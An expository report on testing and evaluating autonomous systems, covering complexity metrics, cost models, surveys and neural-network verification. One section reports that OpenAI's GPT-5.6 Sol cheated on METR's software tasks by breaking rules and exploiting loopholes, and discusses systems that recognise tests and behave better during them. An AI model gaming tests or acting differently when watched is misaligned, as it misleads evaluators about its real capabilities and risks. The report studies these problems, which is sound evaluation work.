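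To find the faulty stage, testers need a record of the sensor data and of how the machine's internal model of the world changed in response. They also need to know what a correct model would have contained, which depends on the task. An accurate model can still lack information that the task requires. For example, a car that measures only how well its wheels grip might brake badly on ice because it has no temperature data.

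A diagnosis may also show that nobody can fix the problem. Sparrow and colleagues describe a radar that detects targets by their movement. If it misses fast vehicles, something is wrong with the implementation. With slow ones, engineers can reduce missed detections only by accepting more false alarms. Some stationary targets may be impossible to distinguish from the objects behind them, whatever the radar's design. For many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which of these cases a team is facing, so the team may spend months trying to fix an inherent limitation.

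Internal measurements also make each successful test more informative. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, wants evidence that a system does the right thing for the right reasons, because the reasons carry over to situations that nobody tested. He cites an analysis of PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that steers a car directly from camera images. The network almost ignored the road surface and responded to features that mark the road's edges. A tester who knows this would try roads with faint or misleading edges, which they would not think to do from a record of successful drives alone.

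Some developers would rather have the system report its own reasons. Haugh and colleagues consider this promising, but someone must then verify the reports, which again requires measuring internal states. Even a complete record has to be interpreted. For example, it takes a lot of work to get from the weights in layer 17 of a network to the conclusion that the network recognises cats by their ears.

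The instruments take up space, add weight and use power, all of which are limited on a small vehicle. Bertolino and Strigini point out that if developers remove the checking code before release, they ship a different program from the one they tested. Developers can instead leave the checks in, or run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any difference.

### When the thing under test keeps changing

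Testers save effort by running a few trials that represent many. They group inputs that should produce the same behaviour, concentrate on the edges of each group, or use covering arrays. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such methods suit AI agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. It extracts 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO sources, and identifies eight assumptions behind them. The table lists four of these assumptions.

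| What testers assume is fixed | How an agent can change it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system's boundary | It gains new tools, data sources or subagents after certification | The certificate describes an earlier configuration |
| The inputs | It chooses which sources to consult | A change in the test conditions also changes what the agent reads, so testers can't separate the two effects |
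| The actions | It combines its tools in ways that nobody listed | Actions that look alike may differ greatly in danger |
| The objective | It reorders its priorities as events unfold | A sensible response to new intelligence can look the same as a misread order |

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who groups both actions as "reassign a unit" and tests only the first will miss the dangerous one.

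The remaining assumptions concern repeated trials, how long evidence stays valid, whether tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole, and whether a human can supervise. Memory undermines the first two, because an agent that remembers earlier trials may behave differently in later ones, even if its version number has not changed. Developers could erase the memory before each trial, but they would then be testing a different agent from the one they intend people to use, which keeps its memory.

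Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and mostly infer these problems from how agents and test methods work. They acknowledge that military testers may have unpublished solutions. They conclude that broad claims about such agents lack support, but narrower ones may be attainable. Developers can, for instance, limit an agent to one role or have a separate program check each proposed action against written rules. Testers can check a rule that no screening unit moves without a commander's approval, even if nobody can list everything the agent might propose.

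Judging an agent's behaviour is harder than judging a single answer because a good result can conceal an unsafe step. Reading every log takes many hours, so some testers have a second language model do it. Richard and colleagues report that in the first benchmark of such judges to use expert annotations, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the verdicts. In another study, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these judges better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to certification.

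### Systems that exploit or recognise a test

Even a carefully built test can produce an unusable result if the oracle has no settled rule for cheating. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set has over 100 tasks and that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

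METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. R&D World reports the results of scoring those runs three ways.

| How METR scored the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

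The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR does not consider any of them robust. Counting the cheating runs as failures may underestimate Sol, which might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it may not be able to do, and leaving them out removes data from some of the most informative tasks. Running the same tasks more often would not settle which scoring rule is right. METR would need tasks with fewer loopholes, or a way to find out what the model can do when it doesn't cheat.

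OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem, which can help testers recognise cheating. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Outside testers may therefore depend on the developer for the access they need to observe a system and for permission to report what they observe.

A system can exploit a loophole without detecting that it is being tested, since it may take the same shortcut in ordinary work. Sol's cheating rate therefore doesn't measure how often it detected a test. Detection is a separate problem because a system that behaves better during tests will look safer than it is. Even software without advanced AI can do this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during those tests.

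Suppose a robot fails in 1 of every 100 dangerous situations on the street. It recognises 90 per cent of staged trials, perhaps by the dummies, and never fails in those. Its failure rate in tests is then 1 in 1,000, so it has a 74 per cent chance of passing a 300-trial test designed to reject it. If testers know the share *r* of trials that the system recognises, they need about

*n* ≈ 3 / [*p* · (1 − *r*)]

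trials, which is ten times as many in this case. To estimate *r*, they could compare the robot's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in tests that closely resemble normal work. For a language model, they could also search its chain of thought for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without writing so. If the system recognises every trial, no number of trials is enough.

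### Scoring the properties early

A planner could score these properties with small exercises before the main test programme. The results below are invented.

| Property | Exercise | Result for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Two teams separately write down the correct behaviour in 100 situations taken from video of the route | They agree on 70 |
| Controllability | The test crew marks which of the 100 situations it could set up on demand | 85 |
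| Observability | Engineers use only the logs to find the stage in which a colleague has planted a fault | They find 12 of 20 |
| Oracle coverage | The oracle judges recordings of behaviour that experts have already rejected | It rejects 45 of 50 |

The first two exercises need only a description of the robot and a video camera. The last two need a simulation or an early prototype. Before either exists, a planner can count how many stages of decision-making will produce a record people can read, and how many requirements have an automatic check.

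The planner can convert some of the results directly into labour. If each of the 30 disagreements takes four people half a day to settle, the team needs 60 person-days before it can write the tests. If people have to judge 3,000 staged trials at ten minutes each, that adds 500 hours. The planner should also record how often the oracle rejects good behaviour, because somebody must investigate every false alarm.

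The scores can be criticised as subjective, because somebody has to choose the situations and plant the faults. Voas concedes this about his own method in *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric*. The planted faults should resemble those that programmers make, but deciding which ones do is a matter of judgement, so he generates them by fixed rules instead. When other researchers repeated one of his examples, the intermediate estimates were quite sensitive to small changes in the settings, although the final results agreed.

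Bertolino and Strigini think planted faults can be realistic in small procedures but don't trust them in complex software, where many failures come from mismatches between modules. Engineers testing a robot would have the same difficulty, because they can plant only faults they can imagine.

A developer could also improve a score without making the robot any better. If the rule were that the robot must stop whenever anything comes within five metres, the two teams would agree almost perfectly, but the robot would hardly ever deliver anything. Independent scorers can at least show how much a result depends on who scores it. If a third team agrees with the others on only 40 of the 100 situations, the planner knows not to rely on the earlier figure of 70.

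## Whether the measures predict human effort

A planner who scores a delivery robot on all of these measures may still not know whether a higher score means more hours of work. Researchers have compared attack surface with reported vulnerabilities, and interaction strength with recorded failures, but those comparisons didn't include the time testers spent. For error propagation complexity, one person did the only timed reviews, reading the safety cases for two versions of a small motor. A metric for ordinary software has been studied for much longer, and its history shows why a high correlation with effort can be misleading.

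### Cyclomatic complexity and program length

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976 as a count of the independent paths through a program. An engineer draws the program as a graph, with a node for each block of instructions and an edge for each possible step from one block to another. For *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* separate pieces of graph,

cyclomatic complexity = *e* − *n* + 2*p*

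Suppose a routine in the delivery robot brakes if an obstacle is close, then turns for home if the battery is low. Its graph has five nodes (two decisions, two actions and the end) and six edges, so its complexity is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. For simple programs like this one, the complexity is one more than the number of yes/no decisions. Three tests can cover the independent paths, so the metric seems like a natural predictor of test effort.

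Long programs usually contain more decisions than short ones. Since the 1980s, researchers have repeatedly found that cyclomatic complexity correlates closely with the number of lines of code, and that it predicts faults and effort largely because it reflects program length. The correlation is weaker for single functions than for whole programs, where both complexity and length are summed across functions.

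Some invented figures show how little a good correlation may be worth. Suppose that, across a set of finished programs, complexity correlates with test hours at 0.80, length correlates with test hours at 0.85, and complexity and length correlate with each other at 0.92. After allowing for length, the correlation between complexity and hours is

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.92) / √[(1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.92²)] ≈ 0.09

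After accounting for length, complexity explains less than 1 per cent of the remaining variation in hours, so a manager who already has a line count would gain almost nothing from measuring complexity too.

Cyclomatic complexity can still help a team find a short function with a suspiciously high number of decisions. It is no use for comparing two neural networks that run the same code with different weights, because both have the same cyclomatic complexity.

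### The shape of a network of requirements

A project has written requirements well before it has lines of code to count. In *Measuring Complexity at the Requirements Stage*, Vierlboeck, Pugliese and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern of links among requirements could predict effort. Members of the group had earlier written software that turns a specification into a network showing which requirements are parts of others, which refer to each other, and which components and people they mention. From a specification for a drone's landing gear, the software extracted 79 requirements and 246 components and people.

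The group's preferred measures are "spectral", meaning that they use the eigenvalues of a matrix. An engineer makes a table with a row and a column for every requirement and enters a 1 wherever two requirements are linked. The eigenvalues are a set of numbers, one per requirement, that depend on the whole pattern of links. Graph energy is the sum of their sizes, ignoring minus signs:

graph energy = Σ |λ|

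Laplacian graph energy uses a table that also includes how many links each requirement has. With *m* links among *n* requirements, and μ for the eigenvalues of this second table, it is

Laplacian graph energy = Σ |μ − 2*m*/*n*|

A simpler measure is density, the number of links divided by the number possible. The measures give different results even for four requirements.

| Arrangement of four requirements | Links | Density | Cyclomatic complexity | Graph energy | Laplacian graph energy |
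|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: one linked to the other three | 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
| Chain: each linked to the next | 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 4.47 | 4.83 |
| Ring: a chain with its ends joined | 4 | 0.67 | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The star and the chain have the same density and cyclomatic complexity. Their energies differ, but the two kinds of energy rank them in opposite order. Both kinds also rank the ring below the chain, although the ring has an extra link and a loop, which engineers generally regard as a complication. These figures treat all requirements and links as equal, whereas Vierlboeck and colleagues gave more weight to complicated components and to the links between them.

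### An experiment with molecules

The group used model molecules instead of real requirements because the time engineers spend on real requirements depends on wording and on what each engineer already knows, as well as on structure. Atoms and bonds can form a network of the same shape as a set of requirements. For example, a requirement divided into smaller requirements branches like dimethyl ether, and a group of requirements that depend on one another in a circle resembles a ring-shaped molecule.

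The researchers recruited 23 people with engineering or technical backgrounds from the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. None had experience of chemistry or molecular modelling. After a practice task, each person had to copy ten assemblies of molecules in a three-dimensional computer program. The researchers expected five tasks to be simple and five to be complex, and gave all ten to each person in a random order. They measured how long each person took to complete each assembly.

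The table compares the measures with the average time for each task and with the individual times. The experiment took place under a 2018 ethics approval, and by the 2026 analysis the group could use individual times from only eight of the ten tasks.

| Measure | Correlation with average time | 95% confidence interval | Variation in individual times explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian graph energy of the assembly | 0.96 | 0.78 to 0.99 | 62.5% |
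| Graph energy of the assembly | 0.95 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 62.1% |
| Average cyclomatic complexity of the molecules | 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.98 | 56.8% |
| Density of the assembly | −0.36 | −0.85 to 0.46 | Not reported |

The measure correlates at 0.96 with the average times, but averaging removes most of the differences between individual attempts. It explains less than two-thirds of the variation in individual times, and Vierlboeck and colleagues consider this figure the better guide to predictive power. Differences between participants explain only another 4 or 5 per cent.

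The intervals are wide because each correlation is based on only eight tasks, however many people did each one. The intervals for graph energy and cyclomatic complexity overlap almost completely, so the experiment is weak evidence that graph energy, the newer measure, is better.

### Whether graph energy beats size

Graph energy depends partly on size, because the energy of two unconnected networks is the sum of their energies. Two separate four-requirement chains have a total energy of 8.94, twice that of one chain. Larger assemblies therefore tend to have more energy, and they also take longer to build.

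When the group divided graph energy by the number of components, the share of variation in times that it explained fell from 61 to 23 per cent. For Laplacian graph energy, the share fell from 61 to 26 per cent. Much of the predictive power therefore probably came from size. The comparison doesn't prove this, since one would expect total time to depend on total complexity rather than complexity per component. A better test would be to check whether total energy improves a prediction that already uses the number of atoms.

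Vierlboeck and colleagues don't report that test, and acknowledge that they didn't compare their measures with a simple count of requirements. They correctly argue that spectral measures can distinguish two subsystems with equal numbers of requirements, but they haven't shown that the subsystem with more energy takes more work. They published the times and the metric values, so other researchers could investigate further.

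Density was easy to outperform because it normally falls as a network grows. The number of possible links rises much faster than the number of actual ones, so a large assembly can have a low density and still take a long time to build. Density's poor result is a good reason not to use it for estimating effort, but it doesn't show that the successful measures measured anything beyond size.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether time rises linearly with graph energy. Vierlboeck and colleagues (2026) say it does, with each extra unit of energy adding about the same time. An earlier study by Sinha and de Weck found that time rose faster than that. Vierlboeck and colleagues attribute the difference to how they weighted components and links, but their own analysis found a statistically significant curve. Including the curve raised the variation explained only from 61 to 62 per cent,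 so it hardly matters within the range of the experiment, though it could make a big difference to the budget for a specification a hundred times larger.

### From molecules to test programmes

Copying a molecule is very different from testing a robot. The participants could see what the finished assembly should look like, whereas testers often have to decide what correct behaviour is before they can check it. Testers may also have to wait for weather such as snow, repair a fault and start again, or decide whether to trust a simulator, none of which the participants had to do. The assemblies were also small, while an industrial specification can contain thousands of requirements written by several organisations.

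Vierlboeck and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for direct tests on requirements, but they still write that requirements with high cyclomatic complexity and many loops need more extensive verification. That is plausible, but they didn't time any verification work. Their result probably applies best to tasks that resemble the experiment, such as working out how a set of requirements fits together, which may be only a small part of a test programme.

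The molecule experiment is most useful as a model for checking other metrics. Researchers could give engineers the safety cases for twenty small designs, time the reviews, and compare how well error propagation complexity and a count of components predict those times. Unlike the molecule experiment, this would time people doing one of the jobs whose difficulty the metric is supposed to predict.

### A cost model for groups of autonomous systems

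Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to predict the cost of a whole test programme while working on a planning tool for the US military. The military wanted to test "systems of systems", which are sets of independently useful machines that work together, such as several drones and a ground station. Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues (2010), in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation*, describe a 2009 workshop where military testers listed their difficulties, including too little accumulated knowledge about testing such systems and too few experienced testers.

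Deonandan (2011), in *A Cost Model for Testing Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems*, adapted a formula that engineers already used to estimate the cost of systems engineering:

person-months = *A* × size^*E* × *M*₁ × *M*₂ × … × *M*₂₀

Size is a weighted total of eight counts: requirements, mission scenarios, critical questions about how the system will perform in use, performance measures, systems, interfaces, tests and stakeholders. Difficult items count for more. The exponent *E* allows for large programmes to require disproportionately more effort, and *A* converts the result into person-months. Each *M* is a multiplier for one cost driver and equals 1 in the normal case.

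| Group | Cost drivers |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Integration with older systems; systems at different stages of development; immature technology; level of autonomy; complexity of the tests |
| Operations | Cooperation between crewed and uncrewed systems; flexibility; coordination of test sites; unexpected behaviour; rate of data collection; automation of data analysis; documentation |
| Understanding | Understanding of the integration requirements; understanding of the architecture |
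| People | Team cohesion; experience and staff turnover; ability; quality of the test process |
| Test environment | Schedule pressure; availability of test resources |

If the weighted size is 200, *A* is 0.25 and *E* is 1, the starting estimate is 50 person-months. If high autonomy multiplies effort by 1.3 and an experienced team multiplies it by 0.85, the estimate becomes about 55. Raising *E* alone to 1.1 increases it to about 94. An estimate from this formula is therefore of little use until someone has determined the constants from real projects.

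The model at least separates size from the other influences, so it could show whether autonomy helps predict effort beyond what size predicts, but its definitions make that harder. The highest autonomy rating requires nearly complete independence from humans, the most complex missions and extreme environments all at once, so a large multiplier might be due to the environment alone. Autonomy also affects the size total, because analysts rate highly autonomous systems as difficult, so the model may count the same effect twice.

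Some of the model's inputs are hard to obtain early. Planners often want the model to help estimate how many tests are necessary, but the number of tests is one of the counts that make up the size input. One cost driver also depends on how much unexpected behaviour the systems will show together, which nobody can rate reliably before testing them.

Deonandan also considered simpler methods, including Ellen George's formula for the effort of integrating software. Effort is the number of defects times the average time to find and fix one, plus the number of test cases times the average time to run one. With 60 defects at 12 hours each and 400 test cases at 1.5 hours each, the total is 1,320 hours. Deonandan objected that the formula makes defects the main problem, whereas army representatives had said they worried more about unexpected behaviour when systems worked together. The criticism is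 fair, but a team can check each part of the formula against its timesheets and could add a term for investigating unexpected behaviour.

### Ten experts and one finished project

To choose the cost drivers, Deonandan asked ten people with at least ten years of testing experience to rate possible influences on effort from 1 to 5. Among the 28 technical factors, the number of systems scored highest, at 4.7. The complexity of integrating them scored 4.6, the number of requirements 4.4, and the type and complexity of the operating environment 4.0. The degree of autonomy of the individual systems ranked 17th, at 3.7. Among the organisational factors, time constraints scored highest, at 4.6, above most of the technical factors.

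These scores are not weights for the formula, so a factor that averages 4.4 doesn't necessarily add twice as much to the cost as one that averages 2.2. The experts gave only three of the 28 technical factors an average below 3.5, the project's threshold for a high impact, so the survey did little to narrow the list.

Deonandan planned to combine expert judgement with project records by a Bayesian method, which gives more influence to whichever source is more certain. Suppose experts think that high autonomy adds 40 per cent to effort, with a standard error of 20 points, while a few project records suggest 10 per cent, with a standard error of 40 points. The combined estimate is

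(40/20² + 10/40²) / (1/20² + 1/40²) = 34 per cent

Expert judgment influences this result most because the records are so uncertain. As projects accumulate, the records would gradually come to outweigh that judgment, and the planner could check whether the experts had been right.

Deonandan could neither calibrate her model nor check it against other completed programmes, because she obtained only one complete set of project data, which she presented as a case study. She cites a rule of thumb that a reliable regression needs about five projects for every variable. Her model has 8 size drivers and 20 cost drivers, so it would need about 140 projects.

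In *Cost and Risk Considerations for Test and Evaluation*, Deonandan, Lane and colleagues explain that test costs are hard to obtain and that autonomous systems have little history. Managers instead started from the cost of similar projects and adjusted it for the new system. Even good records might be hard to interpret. For example, the Predator drone failed its operational tests, but the US Air Force used it anyway, with great success. A record of the hours spent on those tests would not show how much testing Predator would have needed to pass.

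### What practitioners reported

In 2019, a group from West Virginia University and NASA asked engineers about the autonomous systems they had built. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 110 people who had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering, in which developers build software from formal models. Space was the most common industry, at 40 per cent, followed by aviation at 16 per cent and the military at 13 per cent.

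Only 38 of the 110 respondents answered the detailed questions about autonomous components, such as a navigation unit that steers by camera. They rated 50 components on how much difficulty each of six challenges had caused.

| Challenge | Components with moderate or major difficulty |
|---|---|
| System complexity | 67% |
| Uncertain environment | 57% |
| Achieving the desired level of autonomy | 40% |
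| Algorithms that don't always give the same result | 23% |
| People's lack of trust in the system | 15% |
| Interaction between people and computers | 9% |

System complexity came first, but it led an uncertain environment by only about five of the 50 components. The components weren't a random sample, because the researchers recruited through contacts, mailing lists and conferences, and some respondents described several components. Even with a random sample of 50, the margin of error on 67 per cent would be about 13 percentage points either way.

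The low figure for interaction between people and computers does not necessarily count against the argument that shared control makes testing hardest, because many of the engineers may have had little shared control to worry about. Between 50 and 67 per cent of the components had full autonomy in each of four tasks: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

Respondents also described how they verified their systems. Of the 32 who answered, 56 per cent had specifically verified the autonomous functions, 22 per cent had not, and the rest chose "not applicable". Teams mostly used simulation, ordinary software tests and manual reviews, and rarely used automated analysis of models. Of 36 respondents, 83 per cent had checked performance and 56 per cent had checked safety, but only 11 per cent had checked security. Of 33 respondents, only 19 per cent had specifically verified the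 parts they reused from earlier projects.

These gaps complicate predicting effort from past projects. A team that never tested security will have recorded little security-testing effort, however exposed its system was. A regression on such records would predict how much testing teams usually do, not how much they would need to do to reach a stated level of confidence.

The survey is also dated, since only 12 per cent of the components used machine learning. Most relied on written rules, planning software or statistical methods, which avoid some of the difficulties of testing learned components. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out what has changed.

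### What opinions can establish

Experienced engineers know things that project databases don't record, such as why a test slipped by three months, so it is sensible to use their opinions to decide which measures to study first. If most testers had said that integration was easy, researchers would have less reason to count connections.

But "system complexity" can mean almost anything that made a project hard. One engineer may have been thinking of the number of components, another of an algorithm that nobody understood. If people call a system complex because it gave them trouble, its complexity doesn't explain the trouble. The answers also depend on the options offered. The 2019 survey didn't include the difficulty of judging correct behaviour among its six challenges, so the ranking can't be used to compare that difficulty with complexity.

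Researchers could check expert opinion more easily by asking for predictions in hours. Before each new project, several testers would separately estimate the labour from the same short description, and the researchers would later compare the estimates with timesheets. Any proposed metric would then have to predict labour better than both the testers' estimates and size.

### Autonomy and recorded work

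Neither the MIT researchers nor the survey team regressed test cost or duration on level of autonomy. The MIT model includes a multiplier for autonomy, but Deonandan had no data from which to calculate it. The survey recorded difficulties and levels of autonomy, but not hours.

The closest evidence comes from an earlier study in which members of the survey team used records instead of opinions. They examined 772 bugs in the 26 components of the Autonomy Operating System, software for uncrewed aircraft. The autonomous components had significantly more changes than the others, and more bug fixes per thousand lines of code. The rate of bug fixes is better evidence than a raw count of bugs because it accounts for component size.

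Counts of bug fixes still don't measure hours of testing, since one fix may take ten minutes and another a month. Testers may also have found more bugs in the autonomous components because they looked harder there. The study compares autonomous components with conventional ones, so it can't show whether effort keeps rising from one level of autonomy to the next.

Answering the question would require a study of many projects. Suppose that test effort commonly differs by a factor of two between projects of the same size (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), and that a higher level of autonomy raises it by 50 per cent. Researchers would then need about 46 projects at each of the two levels to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They could get more data by comparing components within a project, as in the aircraft software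 study, but those components would share the same team, tools and deadlines.

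## Whether size or structure predicts the cost of formal proof

The dispute over whether size or structure predicts difficulty should be easier to settle for mathematical proof than for human tasks, because the difficulty of a proof problem is the computer time needed to solve it. A program usually takes about the same time whenever it solves the same problem on the same machine, while the hours a human task takes depend on who does it. Researchers can also run the program on thousands of problems.

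### Proving a simple property

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property in every case. One example from Haugh and colleagues is that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. Suppose the control software lets the gun start firing only when the turret is still. A verification program starts with a still turret and a silent gun, and follows every step the software permits. It finds that the gun can start firing and the turret can then start to turn, a sequence called a counterexample because it breaks the rule. If the designers also stop the turret from turning during firing, the program finds that only three of the four combinations of turret and gun states can occur, and none of them breaks the rule. This proves that the design has the property, however long the weapon runs.

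Neural networks are harder to verify because their inputs have too many possible values to check one by one. Many networks consist largely of ReLU (rectified linear) units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A typical property covers a range of inputs. For example, the delivery robot's braking network should output "brake" for every distance reading below one metre.

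### What a worst-case result implies

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method always finds one in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

One such problem, 3-SAT, asks whether someone can set a row of switches so that every rule on a list holds. A rule might be that at least one of switches A, B and C is on. If 1 means on and 0 means off, then the unit

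ReLU(1 − *A* − *B* − *C*)

outputs 1 when all three switches are off and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit per rule can add up the number of broken rules. Extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that determines whether the total can be zero has then solved the puzzle.

The result implies that any exact verifier will probably take impractically long on some large networks. But it can't be used to tell which networks those are, how common they are, or which of two networks will take longer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 switch puzzles, with up to 100 switches and five rules per switch, that a researcher had converted into networks. Puzzles of this kind make verification hard in theory, but four verifiers solved all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds for each.

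### How undecided units multiply the cases

A verifier uses the range of the inputs to calculate the lowest and highest sum that each unit could have. If both are positive, the unit is always on, and if both are negative, it is always off. In either case, the verifier can replace the unit with simple arithmetic. A unit is undecided if its sum could be either positive or negative.

The verifier then calculates limits on the network's output. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into parts and calculates tighter limits for each, a method called branch and bound. It can divide the input range or, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes, treat an undecided unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. The search ends when the verifier has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

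With *k* undecided units, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. Ten units give at most 1,024 cases, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. The actual number can be much lower, as a small example shows. Network A has one input, *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

output = 1.5 − ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose we want to prove that the output is always positive. Both units are undecided and each can output anything from 0 to 1, so the first calculation gives a lower limit of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This limit is too low to prove the output is positive, so the verifier splits on the first unit. If *x* is positive, the second unit outputs zero, so the network's output is at least 0.5. If *x* is negative or zero, the first unit outputs zero and the limit is again 0.5. The proof takes three calculations. Two undecided units could have produced four cases, but there are only two here because deciding one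 unit also decides the other.

Network B has the same input and six units:

output = ReLU(*x* + 2) + ReLU(*x* + 3) + … + ReLU(*x* + 7) − 20

Every unit is always on, because *x* is never below −1. The units output at least 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 21, so the network's output is at least 1. A single calculation verifies network B, even though it has three times as many units as network A.

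Network A is also easier to verify if the input range is narrower. When *x* lies between 0.2 and 1, both units are decided and one calculation is enough. One calculation would also be enough over the full range if we only had to prove that the output stays above −1, even though both units would still be undecided. So the number of undecided units can't predict solving time by itself, because the margin by which the property holds also matters.

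### Competition results and network size

Researchers have held an annual competition for neural-network verifiers since 2020. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 cases. Each case has a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by answering correctly within the limit. The table compares the winner, α,β-CROWN, with PyRAT, which came third, on five groups of cases. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

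| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | 27 seconds | 100% | 10% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 61.5% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% | 59.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 100% | 83% |

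Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard formal proof will be. PyRAT solved most of the cases for the largest network, VGG-16, and few of those for the smallest, a transformer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because VGG-16 had a much longer time limit and some of its cases allowed only one pixel to change. The team that proposed the transformer cases had also removed those that a simple method could prove. But the structure of transformers also makes proof harder, because they contain several kinds of operation that don't reduce to "on" and "off".

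Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the proposers had removed most cases where a standard search could find one. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect results on other networks, so somebody should check its transformer results independently.

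The collision-avoidance networks allow a better comparison because all 45 have 300 units, so size can't explain any difference in solving time between them. α,β-CROWN typically found a counterexample in about 0.3 seconds, but one proof took 12.9 seconds, roughly 40 times as long.

A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple provides indirect evidence about splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then calculates limits on the output, and stops if neither step gives an answer. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 cases (46 per cent) in the main part of the competition without splitting any of them. It solved 149 of 150 cases for malware detectors with 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters, but only half of the cases for much smaller collision-avoidance networks, under a similar time limit. A planner could run a tool like this first to identify cases that are likely to need a long search.

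### Width, input range and training

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, tested six image classifiers on 10,000 images each. Each classifier was trained to resist small changes to an image, and α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to prove that no permitted change would alter the classifier's answer. The table gives the share of images on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time. A change of 2/255 means every colour value in the image may move by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale.

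| Image set and permitted change | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in the first row and made no difference in the second. Size can therefore affect timeouts among networks of the same design, but the effect depends on other conditions.

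The larger permitted change also came with fewer timeouts, the opposite of what we would expect from network A. This is probably because each network was trained for its own permitted change, so the second row differs from the first in training as well as in range. The networks in the second row also misclassify more images, which a verifier can reject at once. But even among correctly classified images, the standard network's timeout rate is about 2.3 per cent in the second row and 7.9 per cent in the first. Training probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, although the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the range.

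*FocusBranch* (2026) tries to prove that changing a few pixels, in any way, cannot alter a classifier's answer. With a limit of 30 minutes for most cases, its verifier proved this for 99.8 per cent of cases with three changeable pixels and 98.8 per cent with four, but only 87.8 per cent over all cases with three to six. Two of the more difficult networks were tested only at three pixels, so the true decline may be steeper. The decline is still mild compared with the growth in combinations, since a 28 by 28 pixel image has about 80 million ways to choose three pixels and 316 trillion ways to choose six. The verifier can handle this growth because it proves the property for large groups of combinations at once.

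The most direct test of undecided units comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing exactly the same outputs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen designed it to make easy cases harder. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 cases in a set that mixed original and rewritten networks, while PyRAT solved 78 per cent. These scores combine both kinds of network, so they don't show how much time the extra undecided units added. The competition's summary tables also omit the number of undecided units, so nobody can use them to calculate how well that number predicts solving time.

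### How much depends on the verifier

Which of two problems is harder can depend on the verifier. α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds on one collision-avoidance case and 3.9 seconds on another, while PyRAT took 13.1 and 25.4 seconds on the same two cases. The number of undecided units also depends on the verifier, because a tool that calculates tighter limits leaves fewer undecided.

Even within one verifier, changing a single rule can greatly affect how many problems it solves. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares four rules that the verifier Marabou can use to choose where to split. On one set of 235 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each, Marabou solved 19 with the worst rule and 47 with the best.

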